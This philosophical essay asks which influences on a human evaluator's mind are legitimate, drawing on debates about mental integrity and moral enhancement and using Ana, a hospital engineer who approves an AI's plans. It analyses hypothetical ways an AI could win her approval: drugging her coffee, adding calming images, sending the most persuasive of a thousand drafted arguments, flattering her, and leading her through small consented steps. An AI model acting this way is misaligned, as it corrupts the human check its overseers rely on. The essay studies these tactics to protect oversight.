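Many people trust words more than pills or electrodes. Someone who does yoga to stay calm, or goes to bed early before a hard decision, would rarely call either an intervention in her own mind, but antidepressants and brain stimulation do seem like interventions, and more suspect ones (The Brains Blog, *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer, “Moral Enhancement”*, 2015). In *Changing our minds* (2010), the philosopher Neil Levy calls evidence and argument the traditional way to change a mind, and regards traditional psychotherapy as in many ways an extension of it. Freud wanted his patients to reach the truth about themselves, though he didn't think simply telling them would be enough.

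If this intuition is right, the boundary is simple: an AI would be allowed to influence Ana, the hospital engineer, through her senses but not by any other route. Argument, education and therapy would be legitimate, while caffeine, antidepressants and implants would count as tampering. Sleep fits neither group, because Ana's own brain does it. An AI could induce it by either route, for instance by dimming the lights or by slipping her a sleeping pill.

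### The parity principle

Levy thinks the route makes no moral difference in itself. In his 2016 talk *Cognitive Enhancement*, he defended what he calls the parity principle, that the means of changing a mind matter only through their effects on the person. Surgery can still be worse than conversation, since Levy accepts that the risks of invasive procedures matter, as Heinrichs points out in *Against Strong Ethical Parity* (2017). If therapy and an implant would change Ana in the same way, therapy is better under the parity principle because it avoids the risks of brain surgery.

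Levy first proposed the principle in 2007, in a strong and a weak version. The strong version relies on the extended mind hypothesis, the view that some of the tools people think with are literally parts of their minds. The standard example is Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, altering it is, other things being equal, as serious as altering his brain. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* that a right to mental integrity would then cover much more than it does on a brain-based view. The weak version, which doesn't depend on where the mind ends, holds that altering a tool is as serious as altering the brain only to the extent that the same objections apply to both.

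In *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014), DeMarco and Ford reject the strong version of the parity principle because they don't think it should rest on the extended mind hypothesis. They also criticise the weak version and substantially modify it, though they accept its assumption that minds depend on outside tools.

Heinrichs adds that the strong version is missing a premise. Even if a notebook is part of Otto's mind, altering it is as bad as altering his brain only if everything that contributes to a mind deserves equal protection. Heinrichs doubts that it does, giving the example of a baseball fielder who catches a high ball by running so that it seems to travel in a straight line. The ball is part of how the fielder solves the problem, but nobody would give it anything like the moral value of his legs or his visual cortex.

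Whether a tool has moral value of its own matters less for an evaluator. If someone altered Ana's log of the battery tests, she might approve the plan on false grounds, just as she might if someone altered her memory of the tests. The reason for objecting is the same in both cases, which is all the weak version requires. Protecting only Ana's brain would therefore not be enough to protect her judgement.

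### Control over what comes in

Two legal scholars, Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, argued in 2014 that the route matters. Ligthart (2025) sets out their distinction in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. An indirect intervention reaches the brain through the senses, even if the person doesn't consciously notice it, and her psychological processes then handle it. A direct intervention reaches the brain by any other route. Bublitz and Merkel's examples of direct interventions include secretly spraying someone with oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, and putting a magnetic coil over someone's head.

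Bublitz and Merkel base their argument on control. When Ana reads an argument, she can question it, compare it with what she knows and decide how much weight to give it. She has less control over an image that flashes past too quickly for her to notice, and less still over a drug, which changes her brain chemistry without any step at which she could object. Bublitz and Merkel acknowledge that people don't fully control their own minds, since we can't concentrate whenever we wish or change a belief just by wanting to. But they argue that direct interventions leave us with even less control than we usually have.

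In his 2016 talk, Levy replied that interventions that pass through a person's psychology can destroy just as much control as those that bypass it. He added that indirect interventions currently threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb.

The claim about rules of thumb is open to doubt because it compares the total harm done by each route, whereas a warning sign is useful if it is rarely a false alarm. People see and hear things all day, mostly without harm, but hardly anyone has an innocent reason to drug another person without asking. Covertly drugging someone can therefore be strong evidence of wrongdoing, even if words do more damage overall.

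Levy's claim about control has better support. Ligthart reports a similar objection from the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, who draws on Daniel Kahneman's work in psychology to argue that people often can't control indirect influences. The participants in the AI persuasion experiments were bad at noticing false claims. They had the opportunity for control that Bublitz and Merkel describe but made little use of it.

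Bublitz concedes that people have limited control even over what they consciously perceive, as when a heartbreaking story moves them. But he suggests that the brain as a whole has more control over stimuli it evolved to process than over electricity, magnetic fields or drugs. He describes this as an empirical assumption that may have exceptions. A fast AI persuader may be one, since our ancestors faced arguments only from other people.

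### Why "it targets the mind" is not the answer

One possible explanation of the difference is that words change the mind while drugs change the brain. The ethicists Focquaert and Schermer (2015) drew roughly this distinction in *Moral Enhancement* when they asked whether it matters how someone sets out to improve a person's moral judgement. They described talk therapy as changing thoughts and thereby the brain, and deep brain stimulation as changing the brain and thereby thoughts.

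Bublitz objected that this makes sense only if mind and brain are separate. Every mental state has a counterpart in the brain, so nobody can change one without changing the other, and any intervention, including a conversation, first causes a physical process in the brain. The intervener's aim doesn't distinguish changing the brain from changing the mind either, because a doctor who prescribes an antidepressant to raise serotonin is ultimately trying to relieve the depression, as is a therapist.

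"Direct" also can't mean that the intervention takes fewer steps. Bublitz compares someone who watches psychedelic patterns on a large screen with someone who swallows a drug that produces the same visions. The patterns set off activity in the brain as soon as they reach the retina. The drug must first be digested and metabolized, cross from the blood into the brain and alter the visual system there. By that measure the screen is more direct than the drug, but people use the word the other way around, calling the drug more direct.

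Bublitz therefore proposed a technical definition. Indirect interventions are stimuli that people perceive through their outward senses, and all other interventions are direct. This definition doesn't allow degrees of directness or depend on any theory of how mind and brain are related. He argues that the route still matters morally because people have more control over what arrives by some routes than by others. Focquaert and Schermer accepted the objection and agreed that it is meaningless to ask whether an intervention targets the mind or the brain first.

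The new definition also has difficult cases, such as the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve, bypassing the damaged part of the ear. If Ana had one, a colleague's argument would reach her brain as an electric current from a surgically implanted device, but she could still question the argument like anyone else. The definition has to either count the implant as one of her outward senses or treat an ordinary conversation as a direct intervention. The first choice is clearly better because Ana can understand and assess what she hears, and that has little to do with how it reaches her brain.

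### Taking part in the change

Focquaert and Schermer think the direct–indirect distinction matters only because it tends to track the distinction between active and passive interventions. Active interventions work through the person's own effort, whereas passive ones work without it. Cognitive behavioural therapy is active because patients have to practise new ways of thinking. Deep brain stimulation is passive because the current affects the brain without any effort from the patient. They consider antidepressants more passive than therapy but potentially more active than stimulation.

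They worry about what passive interventions might do to a person's autonomy and identity. Therapy works gradually, so a patient can notice how she is changing and welcome some changes, resist others or stop treatment. An electric current or a drug may change her abruptly or in ways she doesn't notice. The Dutch patient whose implant made him manic is a strong example, since he regained insight into his condition only when his doctors changed the settings.

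Bublitz gave two counterexamples. In the first, a government organises nationwide screenings of a film about Yazidis who flee enslavement by the Islamic State and cross to Europe in an unsafe boat. The film reaches people through their senses and changes many viewers' opinions on immigration, although they just sit passively and watch. In the second, someone takes LSD, which doesn't reach her brain through her senses. She spends the next few hours actively monitoring her own mind, exploring her altered senses and thinking about questions that now look different to her. This mental work seems to influence the drug's effects on her.

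Bublitz also doubted that only active interventions leave room for reflection. Someone can think about what a pill did to her once it wears off and decide whether to take another. She can also control a device without mental effort, for example by adjusting the settings of her own stimulator. Those changes may be easier to reverse than the effects of therapy. He concluded that activity is usually a sign of control, and that control is what matters.

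Focquaert and Schermer largely agreed, and said they would consider treating active participation as one aspect of control. They defended the more modest claim that direct interventions are more likely to compromise reflection, because their effects can be abrupt or hidden. The LSD user doesn't refute this claim, since it is about likelihood. But on this view, the person's effort alone no longer determines whether an intervention is acceptable.

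Even real effort may not protect an evaluator. The Brains Blog describes an objection from another commentator, Simon Gaus, that people doing yoga or receiving a moral education are often not aware enough of its influence to reflect on it. Persuasion can also work because of the listener's effort, as it may have for the readers in the caffeine experiments. An AI could ask Ana to list three advantages of its plan before she rates it. She would be working hard, and every thought would be her own, but the exercise would leave out the disadvantages.

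### Calming Spray and Calming Walls

These examples differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much the route itself matters. In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Thomas Douglas isolates this factor by imagining two prisons where some prisoners have been attacking others.

In Douglas's first case, Calming Spray, a prison superintendent releases a visible, scentless spray into the corridors. It acts on a region of the brain and reduces extreme aggressive impulses. In the second, Calming Walls, a superintendent paints the corridors a soothing green, and seeing the colour has the same effect. Both superintendents announce their plans and obey the law, but neither asks the prisoners for consent. The spray and the paint are harmless to health and have no other significant mental effects. They prevent equally serious violence, and their effects last equally long.

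Douglas thinks that most people would object to the spray, and he finds the paint innocent. An obvious explanation for the difference is that the spray enters the prisoners' bodies. To test this, he adds a third case, Antiviral Spray, in which a superintendent uses a similar spray to stop an outbreak of a respiratory disease. This spray makes infected prisoners less contagious but doesn't make them any better, and it has no mental effects. It intrudes on the body as much as Calming Spray does, yet Douglas suspects that most people would object to it less. If so, part of the objection to Calming Spray must be to its effect on the mind.

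The best-known objection of this type is that the spray bypasses reason. The philosopher John Harris has criticised drugs meant to improve people's morals for cutting out thought and reflection. Douglas replies that Calming Spray doesn't stop prisoners from thinking, and that a calmer prisoner may have more room to think before he hits someone. The objection must therefore be that the first change in the prisoner's motives doesn't come from a process that responds to reasons. A class in which prisoners read about victims of violence would be different, because any change would come from engaging with what they read. But the green paint doesn't give prisoners a reason to be calm either, since it calms them through a subconscious mechanism when they see it.

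That last step is an assumption, and a defender of the distinction could challenge it. On some theories of aesthetics, a colour can really be calming, so calm is a fitting response to it. Seeing the walls might then engage something like reason. Douglas rules this out by stipulation, which is fair in a thought experiment, but his argument therefore applies only to sights that work on people in this automatic way.

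Douglas concludes that prisoners can monitor the influence of the second superintendent's paint barely better than that of the first superintendent's spray. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to people's surroundings that steer their choices, often argue that nudges are transparent. A cafeteria can announce that it will put healthier food at eye level, and customers can see where the food is. But the spray is as transparent as the paint in these ways, since both officials announce their plans and prisoners can see both the spray and the walls. The paint does let prisoners observe the first step of its influence, which is their own perception of green, but everything after that is hidden from them.

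The remaining possibility is that people can resist what they see more easily than what they inhale. Douglas considers three points at which prisoners might resist the paint:

- They could avoid looking at it, but only by doing something extreme such as keeping their eyes closed for long periods. Prisoners could avoid the spray by wearing a gas mask. Douglas stipulates that both methods are equally costly.
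- They could look at the walls and refuse to believe that they are green. Hardly any philosopher thinks that people can choose such beliefs, and the colour might calm them without any belief at all.
- They could see the green and resist becoming calmer. The process is subconscious, so they can't control it directly. They might work themselves into a rage to counteract it, but Douglas stipulates that this would work equally well against the spray.

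Most people would presumably still object more to the spray, even though it is now no harder to resist than the paint. Douglas also rejects an appeal to what the superintendent has a right to control, namely her walls but not the prisoners' brains. He ends with a trilemma, a choice among three positions that each have an awkward consequence:

- The mental effects of Calming Spray are no more of a problem than those of Calming Walls. In that case, the main objection to the spray must be that it enters the body, and it is hardly worse than Antiviral Spray.
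- Both are seriously wrong because of what they do to the mind. In that case, many nudges that people consider harmless are also suspect.
- The spray really is worse because of what it does to the mind, but nobody can satisfactorily explain why. In that case, the whole distinction rests on intuition.

Douglas doesn't choose between them. He also accepts that he may have overlooked a relevant difference, and he addresses his argument only to people who think the paint is harmless.

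Bublitz's position can survive much of this because his claim is about what usually happens. His later chapter, *Why Means Matter*, argues that direct interventions regularly bypass people's resistance and control. Douglas deliberately made his two cases equally hard to resist, so they can't show that drugs and sights are equally hard to resist in general. They do show that if the route matters because of control, it shouldn't matter when control is equal. Bublitz also argues, independently of control, that direct interventions misappropriate the brain's mechanisms. Someone could say this of the spray but not the paint, though it's hard to see why if both trigger the same calming process.

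Douglas asks whether a superintendent wrongs the prisoners. The trilemma is less troublesome if we ask instead whether an evaluator's approval still works as a check. Suppose that green paint in Ana's office made her mind blackouts less, so that she approved more plans, both sound and flawed. A spray with exactly the same effect on her would damage her judgement just as much. We can say this without saying that the paint and the spray would wrong her equally. The spray might still be worse for Ana as a person, because it enters her body without her consent.

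Douglas has since moved away from drawing the line according to how an influence reaches the brain. He now defends a right against mental interference that covers some visual influences, such as subliminal images, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026).

### Ana's coffee and a picture of a quiet ward

Coffee fails the sensory test because, although Ana can taste and smell it, the caffeine reaches her brain through her blood. Suppose the AI instead opens its plan with a photograph of patients asleep in a softly lit hospital ward at night. The photograph passes the test and contains no information about the batteries, but it reassures Ana and raises her chance of approving the plan by as much as coffee does.

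Neither the coffee nor the photograph works by giving Ana a reason to approve the plan. But if she is tired, caffeine may help her judge it, much as a calmer prisoner may be able to think more clearly. The photograph doesn't help her judge the plan. She also knows roughly what coffee does to her, whereas she might never suspect that the photograph had affected her rating. And she can decline the coffee, but she can't easily avoid a picture at the top of a document she has to read. Reminding herself afterwards that the photograph proves nothing might help, if she had noticed its effect.

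The difference would matter most if the plan were flawed. Coffee might then help Ana reject it, whereas the photograph would reassure her as readily as if the plan were sound. So the sensory test allows the photograph, which makes her a worse check on the AI, and rules out the coffee, which probably makes her a better one.

The sensory criterion also doesn't distinguish one picture from another. If the AI replaced the photograph with a graph of the batteries' charge during a four-hour test, the graph would still reach Ana through her eyes. She could ask who ran the test and how much power the hospital was drawing at the time, and a bad answer could change her mind. A forged graph would also reach her through her eyes.

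A rule about the route could still be useful as one safeguard among several. *Why Means Matter* recommends that the law prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and permit indirect ones unless there is a reason to object. A similar rule for AI would forbid an AI to drug Ana's coffee but allow her to pour herself a cup. The rule would rarely restrict an AI with honest aims, which should hardly ever need to drug its evaluator in secret. But an AI that can only send Ana text and images would never break this rule, however badly it distorted her judgement.

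## Is influence that bypasses reason the kind to forbid?

The sensory test allows the photograph of a quiet ward, but a rule against bypassing Ana's reason would forbid it, because the picture calms her without giving her any reason to trust the batteries. Philosophers have defended such rules mainly in a debate about moral enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to make people kinder, fairer or less violent.

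### Why reasons might matter

Harris, who objected that such drugs cut out thought, holds that acting morally depends on judging what to do, all things considered. Someone who claims to have acted morally must be ready to defend the action, and he adds, in a passage that *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes, that "I just felt like it" would never be enough. A drug that directly changes feelings removes the step between impulse and action at which a person could ask whether the impulse is right. That step matters because acting on kind feelings can be wrong. Harris points out that we may be obliged to hurt someone to defend others, even if we would rather not.

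Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, explains that Harris would still accept a drug that reduced xenophobia by improving people's thinking in general, so that they believed fewer false stereotypes. Harris puts such a drug in the same class as wide reading. He therefore distinguishes changes that make thinking more accurate from changes that skip it, rather than pills from words as the sensory test does.

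Harris also worries, less convincingly, that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Huang replies in *Moral Enhancement, Self-Governance, and Resistance* that this argument would condemn moral education too, since education also aims to make people less likely to do wrong.

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, separates education from drugs by how people treat each other. A teacher who wants to change a pupil's values must be ready to justify them with reasons the pupil should accept, and a good enough counterargument may change the teacher's mind instead. Sparrow thinks this treats the pupil as an equal, even if the pupil is an infant who can't argue yet. Someone who drugs another person to change her values need only consider whether the drug works, and so treats her as an object. Sparrow thinks this difference remains even when the lesson and the drug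 have exactly the same effect on the brain, which conflicts with Levy's parity principle.

Sparrow's second argument is about what it takes to act for a reason. We admire someone for helping a person in need partly because we assume she wouldn't have been moved in the same way if there had been no need. A drug that fills her with love for everyone doesn't make her motives depend on reasons in this way. A better drug would have to make her love only what deserves it.

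For an evaluator, the second argument matters more. The hospital relies on Ana's approval because it assumes she would have refused a flawed plan. If she would have approved a flawed one anyway, her approval is worthless, however respectfully the AI treated her. Sparrow's point about equality is still useful in practice. If Ana can correct errors she finds in the AI's course on power systems, she is checking the AI as well as learning from it.

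Shaw (2014) argues that the state would objectify criminal offenders if it used brain interventions to instil particular values in them. But she thinks it may be acceptable to use such interventions to strengthen abilities that responsible people need, such as self-control. Her distinction is close to the one between Ana's standard and Ana's capacity. Neither kind of intervention works by giving the offender reasons, so Shaw's view would allow some influences that bypass reason.

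Douglas's reply to Harris gives cases where that seems right. A man who keeps cheating on his partners stays away from the bars where he is tempted. Someone who feels too little sympathy for the global poor sets his television to flash pictures of poverty too briefly for him to notice. A judge named James, who knows that a racist upbringing still biases him against African-American defendants, could take a drug that reduces the bias. All three men choose the influence themselves, so the cases don't tell us what an AI may do to somebody else. But James's case shows that an influence that bypasses reason once can improve later reasoning. The colour of a defendant's skin is no evidence of guilt, so with less bias his rulings would depend more on the evidence. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* allows such treatments even within a theory that makes reasoning central to morality,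 because some emotions cloud reasoning. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, go further and argue that moral enhancement cannot work without moral reasoning.

### Douglas's right against mental interference

The most developed version of the criterion is now in Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026). The book defends a right against actions that significantly alter a person's mental states through processes that do not respond to the reasons for or against the change.

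The word "significantly" excludes trivial effects. In an earlier paper, *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), Douglas compared the right to the one people have over their bodies. Someone who switches on a light sends photons into your eyes, but the effect is too slight to violate your rights, and he assumed that some effects on the mind are equally slight.

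A process is reasons-sensitive if its outcome would have been different had the relevant reasons been different. Douglas contrasts truthfully telling someone that rain is forecast with stimulating her brain to produce the same belief. If the forecast had been for sunshine, the honest informant would have said so and she would have believed something else, but the stimulation would still have made her expect rain. Which reasons are relevant depends on the mental state. For a belief they are the evidence, and for fear they include whether there is any danger.

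Meeting both conditions isn't always enough. *Protecting Minds* claims only that the right covers some actions of this kind. In the 2024 paper, Douglas also allows that people can waive or forfeit the right, and that stronger considerations can outweigh the duty behind it.

### Lucien's bad mood

Douglas argues for the right partly from cases. In the 2024 paper, your housemate Lucien has been gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you attach electrodes to his head and run a small current through the mood centres of his brain, which cheers him up for a week and has no other effects. Most readers will agree that you have wronged him. Douglas then changes the story step by step to rule out explanations that don't mention a right over the mind:

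- You gave Lucien no chance to refuse. But people also compliment strangers on their clothes without asking first, and that changes minds too. Something else must explain why Lucien was entitled to refuse.
- You reduced his control over his mood. In the next version, a brain tumour fixes his gloom at a level he can't alter, so he has no control to lose.
- You made his mood depend on someone else's interference. Now a barista has been spiking his coffee with a drug that makes him gloomy, so it already did.
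- You interfered with his reasoning. In this version, the barista's drug makes him gloomy only in dreams about clouds, which contain no words or story and which he never remembers. You make the dreams a little less gloomy, and his waking mind stays as it was.
- You interfered with his body. Douglas finally imagines a current that changes the brain just as much but has no mental effect. He finds this less seriously wrong than changing the dreams, or at least wrong in a different way.

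He concludes that this leaves a right against interference with the mind. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) offer a simpler pair of cases. One barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in the coffee of a customer who looks sad, and another secretly gives an asthma drug to a customer who is wheezing. Both drugs intrude on the body to about the same degree, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or differently wrong.

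The argument depends heavily on the cloud dreams, where Douglas says only that you wrong Lucien "at least mildly". A reader who doesn't share that intuition can stop at the previous step, which is a right against interference with reasoning. The case also shows that Douglas's question differs from the one about evaluators. If an AI brightened dreams that Ana never remembered, it might well wrong her, but it wouldn't have tampered with her judgement, because her verdicts on plans would be the same.

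Douglas's other argument starts from self-ownership, the idea that people own themselves in something like the way they own property. He argues that if we own ourselves, we own our minds, and that owning our minds gives us a right against interference with them. This argument gives the right a foundation that the cases can't supply, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects self-ownership.

### Subliminal images and loot boxes

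In 2024 Douglas counted an influence as interference if it worked by purely physical means, such as a current or a drug, but he didn't think that covered every case. In one last version of the story, while Lucien sleeps, you play a sound like the buzz of a lamp that was on when he once received good news. He subconsciously associates the sound with the news, and his dream becomes happier. Association is a mental process, so the means aren't purely physical, but this still looked like interference to Douglas. He left open how to include such cases without including too much. The 2026 definition includes them because its test is whether the process is sensitive to reasons.

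Subliminal images are covered for the same reason. If an online shop flashes a smiling face beside a product too quickly for customers to notice, they may come to like the product, and they would like it just as much if it were badly made. Loot boxes, which are bundles of random rewards sold in computer games, work by conditioning. An occasional prize strengthens the habit of buying, whether or not the next box is worth its price. Players can see the box and its price, so the influence isn't hidden as it is with a subliminal image. But knowing that the next box is a bad buy may do little to weaken the habit.

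### Would such a right forbid too much?

Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, doubt that anyone needs a right to mental integrity. One of their objections is that some definitions are so broad that people would violate the right all the time, which trivialises the serious cases. Another is that the right is superfluous, because existing concepts such as manipulation, privacy, bodily rights and harm already explain what is wrong with most violations. They recommend using those concepts or settling on a much narrower definition.

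Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, develops the first objection by comparing minds with houses. If any intrusion on your property violated your rights, your neighbour couldn't exercise his own property rights by cooking with the windows open, because particles of food would drift into your home. Other people also influence our minds constantly, and Crutchfield finds no morally relevant difference between these everyday influences and new technologies that would justify strong protection against only the technologies. Douglas himself had noticed a similar problem. Someone who wears perfume on a date may attract the other person without giving any reason, and hardly anyone would call that a violation.

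Some philosophers accept a demanding rule anyway. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* argues for a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which would protect people from advertising and nudges that give them none. Under this right, the only fully permissible way to influence someone's thinking would be to engage their ability to reason. An AI could hardly follow this rule exactly, since even a plain report has an order, a tone and a typeface that may affect a reader slightly without giving her a reason.

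Narrower definitions avoid this but miss cases that matter for oversight. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2023) limits the concept to technologies that bypass reasoning in ways that reliably alienate people from their own mental states. That could exclude a drug that makes an evaluator cheerful and trusting, because she may still feel like herself. Ienca and Andorno's definition, which Ligthart quotes, requires direct manipulation of neural signals, lack of consent, and physical or psychological harm. It could exclude the same drug if the harm falls on the patients who depend on her judgement and not on her.

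Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, answers Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel by comparing the right to mental integrity with rights that protect the integrity of a body, a territory or a set of data. Each protects a boundary to keep an underlying system working as a whole. Aas argues that the mind's boundary differs from that of the body or the self, and that crossing it without consent need not count as trespass. This weakens the objection that the right demands too much, because ordinary influences can cross the boundary without wronging anyone. Aas still has to specify the boundary, which he admits is difficult.

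His idea suits evaluators well. In Ana's case, the system to protect is the one that turns evidence about a plan into a verdict on it. A colleague's perfume is unlikely to disrupt that system. A reassuring photograph might disrupt it only slightly, but an AI that put one at the top of every plan would gain a small advantage each time, and over hundreds of plans some bad ones would get through. So the effect could matter to the hospital even if it is too small to wrong Ana.

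### From argument to implants

Douglas and Forsberg doubt that a persuasive argument would infringe anyone's mental integrity, and argument seems certain to pass a test of sensitivity to reasons if the test examines only the reader's thinking. Suppose the AI drafts a thousand arguments for its plan, predicts Ana's response to each and sends the one most likely to win her approval. She reads it critically and would have rejected a weaker one, so her own thinking is sensitive to reasons. But if she had been likely to reject it, the AI would have sent another. If the AI can find a winning argument for a flawed plan as easily as for a sound one, her approval no longer depends on whether the plan is sound, so the whole process, from the AI's search to her verdict, is not sensitive to reasons. Douglas's definition can cover this case only if the process includes the search.

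The experiments on political persuasion, in which models argued for whatever position the researchers had set, suggest that this is a realistic worry.

Education raises the question of whether the learner has to be aware of the reasons. As part of her course, Ana might mark a hundred wiring diagrams and learn each time whether she had found the fault. She could become good at finding faults without being able to say how. The training works partly by reward, as a loot box does, but it rewards her when the fault is where she said it was. She therefore learns to respond to real faults, and it would be strange to forbid the training because she can't explain how she finds them.

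Sleep and caffeine fail the test if we look only at how they work. Caffeine would make Ana more alert whether or not alertness was useful to her. Yet both can restore a tired person's ability to reason. A rule against every influence that bypasses reason would forbid the AI from dimming the lights in the evening to help her sleep before a decision, and the hospital would get a worse evaluator.

Some therapeutic processes are sensitive to reasons, such as testing an anxious thought against the evidence, while others bypass reason. Douglas describes systematic desensitisation as a treatment for fear of spiders. It exposes patients to increasingly spider-like things and can reduce the fear without correcting any false belief. If Ana's fear of blame is far out of proportion, a similar treatment could help her pay more attention to the plan's merits.

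An antidepressant or an implant could have the same benefit, much as the drug might for Judge James. The Dutch patient's judgement came back after his doctors changed his stimulator's settings, though they gave him no reasons. But either treatment could also make Ana care less about blackouts, and we can't tell from the mechanism alone which effect it has had.

### Sleep and a euphoriant compared

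Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how an influence changed Ana's judgement. In this invented example, she reviews plans whose quality is already known. When exhausted, she approves 60% of the sound plans and 50% of the flawed ones. After a good night's sleep, she approves 80% and 20%. After taking a euphoriant, a drug that makes her feel wonderful, she approves 95% and 92%.

Sensitivity, *d′*, is the gap between her two approval rates, measured on a bell curve:

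*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of sound plans Ana approves, and *F* is the share of flawed plans she approves. The function *z* converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve with that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.842 and, by symmetry, *z*(20%) is −0.842. If Ana approved sound and flawed plans at the same rate, *d′* would be zero.

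| Ana's state | *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) | *d′* | Approved plans that are sound, if half of all plans are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted | 0.253 − 0 | 0.25 | 55% |
| After sleep | 0.842 − (−0.842) | 1.68 | 80% |
| After the euphoriant | 1.645 − 1.405 | 0.24 | 51% |

Neither sleep nor the drug gave Ana a reason to approve anything, but they affected her record differently. Sleep made her approval informative, whereas after the drug an approved plan is hardly more likely to be sound than one picked at random. An AI that wanted only her approval would still choose the drug, because it raises her chance of approving a sound plan to 95%, compared with 80% after sleep. If the plan were flawed, the AI would have even more reason to choose the drug, because sleep would cut her chance of approving it from 50% to 20%.

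Measuring sensitivity alone would miss the problem with the drug, because *d′* falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. Her criterion, *c*, which is minus the average of the two *z* values, moved from −0.13 to about −1.5, and a negative value means a leaning towards yes. If the hospital knew about the shift, it could ask Ana to rank the plans and approve only the best of them, since a change in her threshold needn't change her ranking. It can't make that correction if the AI drugged her in secret.

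The same method can catch the AI that searches for a winning argument, but only if Ana sees the test plans with the AI's arguments attached. Her *d′* might be excellent on plans shown without arguments and still be a poor guide to how she judges when the AI is trying to persuade her.

The method fails when the influence changes what Ana counts as a sound plan. In another invented set of 100 plans, 50 are sound by anyone's standard, 30 are plainly flawed, and 20 are cheap but carry a small risk of a two-minute blackout on a quiet ward. Ana counts those 20 as flawed before a course of antidepressants and as sound afterwards. Both before and after, she approves 90% of the plans she counts as sound and 10% of those she counts as flawed.

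Her *d′* falls from 2.56 to 1.48 if we use her old standard, but rises from 1.73 to 2.56 if we use her new one. The drug therefore seems to have damaged her judgement by the old standard and improved it by the new. Both calculations use the same verdicts and differ only in how they label the 20 cheap plans. Counting her mistakes cannot show which labels are right.

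## Does the evaluator's consent make an influence legitimate?

Counting Ana's mistakes can't settle whose standard to use, so one solution is to let her decide. Surgeons similarly may operate on a patient who agrees but not on one who refuses, however much good the operation would do.

A rule based on consent gives intuitive answers in cases that the rules about the senses and about reasons handled poorly. It permits the coffee Ana pours for herself, the antidepressant her doctor prescribes and even an implant, if she agrees to them. It forbids an AI from slipping the same antidepressant into her coffee.

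### What makes consent valid

Medical ethicists usually hold that a patient's consent is valid only if she has the capacity to decide, is adequately informed and agrees voluntarily, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

In many Western countries the law presumes that adults have this capacity, as Hawkins and Charland (2020) note in *Decision-Making Capacity*. That presumption makes capacity only a rough test for evaluators. Like the current in the invented case of Ruth, a drug could change how much Ana minds a blackout and still leave her able to understand and weigh the facts.

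Lies about a treatment invalidate consent to it, and so does using Latin terms to hide a grim prognosis. Ethicists are less certain about milder manipulation, such as opening and closing a report with the hopeful news. Threats make consent involuntary, and many ethicists also distrust consent from a patient who fears worse care if she refuses to join her doctor's study. Ana would be in a similar position if her manager suggested that she take something to calm her nerves.

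These requirements should be stricter in some cases than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that robust consent tends to be necessary when an intervention is risky, when it involves controversial values, or when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. An AI that earns reward from Ana's approval has a severe conflict of interest, so it should have to meet strict requirements.

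### Influences nobody asks permission for

An influence can be legitimate without explicit consent. People rarely ask for consent before they argue with someone, and they couldn't easily get informed consent anyway, because fully describing an argument means giving it. A hospital doesn't ask its engineers before it changes the office lighting. Most people accept public health advertisements and nudges even when the authorities disclose little about them, and a busy nurse doesn't owe a patient a long explanation of the remote risks of a clean needle.

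A defender of the rule could reply that Ana consents tacitly, as a patient does when she silently holds out her arm for the needle. By opening the AI's plan, Ana agrees to read a case for it. But tacit consent covers only what a person can expect, and Ana may not expect the AI to have drafted a thousand arguments and sent the one most likely to persuade her.

Medical consent also depends heavily on risk and on intrusion into the body. A doctor needs permission for an intimate examination but probably not to look at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk. Under the same rules, an AI would need Ana's permission to give her a mild pill but not to send her a message that changed her verdict far more.

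If the AI asked Ana's permission for everything, she would probably stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code already approve almost every command it asks about.

### How Ana came to say yes

Ana's consent can also be a product of earlier influence. Suppose that on Friday the AI offers to arrange therapy for her fear of blame, and she agrees. She is competent, nobody has threatened her, and she knows what the therapy involves. We can trace her agreement back in three steps:

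1. Ana agreed on Friday because of an article she read on Wednesday about anxious engineers who rejected safe plans. The article was accurate, but the AI had picked it from hundreds because it predicted that this one would persuade her.
2. She had consented to receive such articles. On Monday she switched on a setting that lets the AI recommend reading.
3. She switched the setting on because the AI had spent the previous month praising her work, which made her trust it. Nobody had asked her whether she wanted that.

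If an influence is legitimate only when the evaluator consents to it, and that consent counts only when legitimate influences produced it, then each act of consent requires an earlier one, and eventually there is no earlier one. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, makes a similar point about people's ends, the things they ultimately want. We may choose some of our ends on the basis of others, but at some point those others came from our families, our friends or the media.

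The regress doesn't make all consent worthless. We could stop it at influences that had nothing to do with the AI. Ana's parents shaped what she agrees to, but they weren't trying to get a generator plan approved. That seems a sensible place to stop, but we would be choosing it based on the influence's source and purpose, which is a different criterion from consent.

Ana can consent to each change in a series without consenting to the series as a whole. She might agree to a course, then to therapy, and then, calmer by that point, to an implant she would have refused at the start. An AI that planned the order could lead her through small, agreed steps to an outcome she would never have chosen. To prevent this, the AI would have to describe the end of the series to Ana at the start, and she would have to be able to judge it.

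### Agreeing to become someone else

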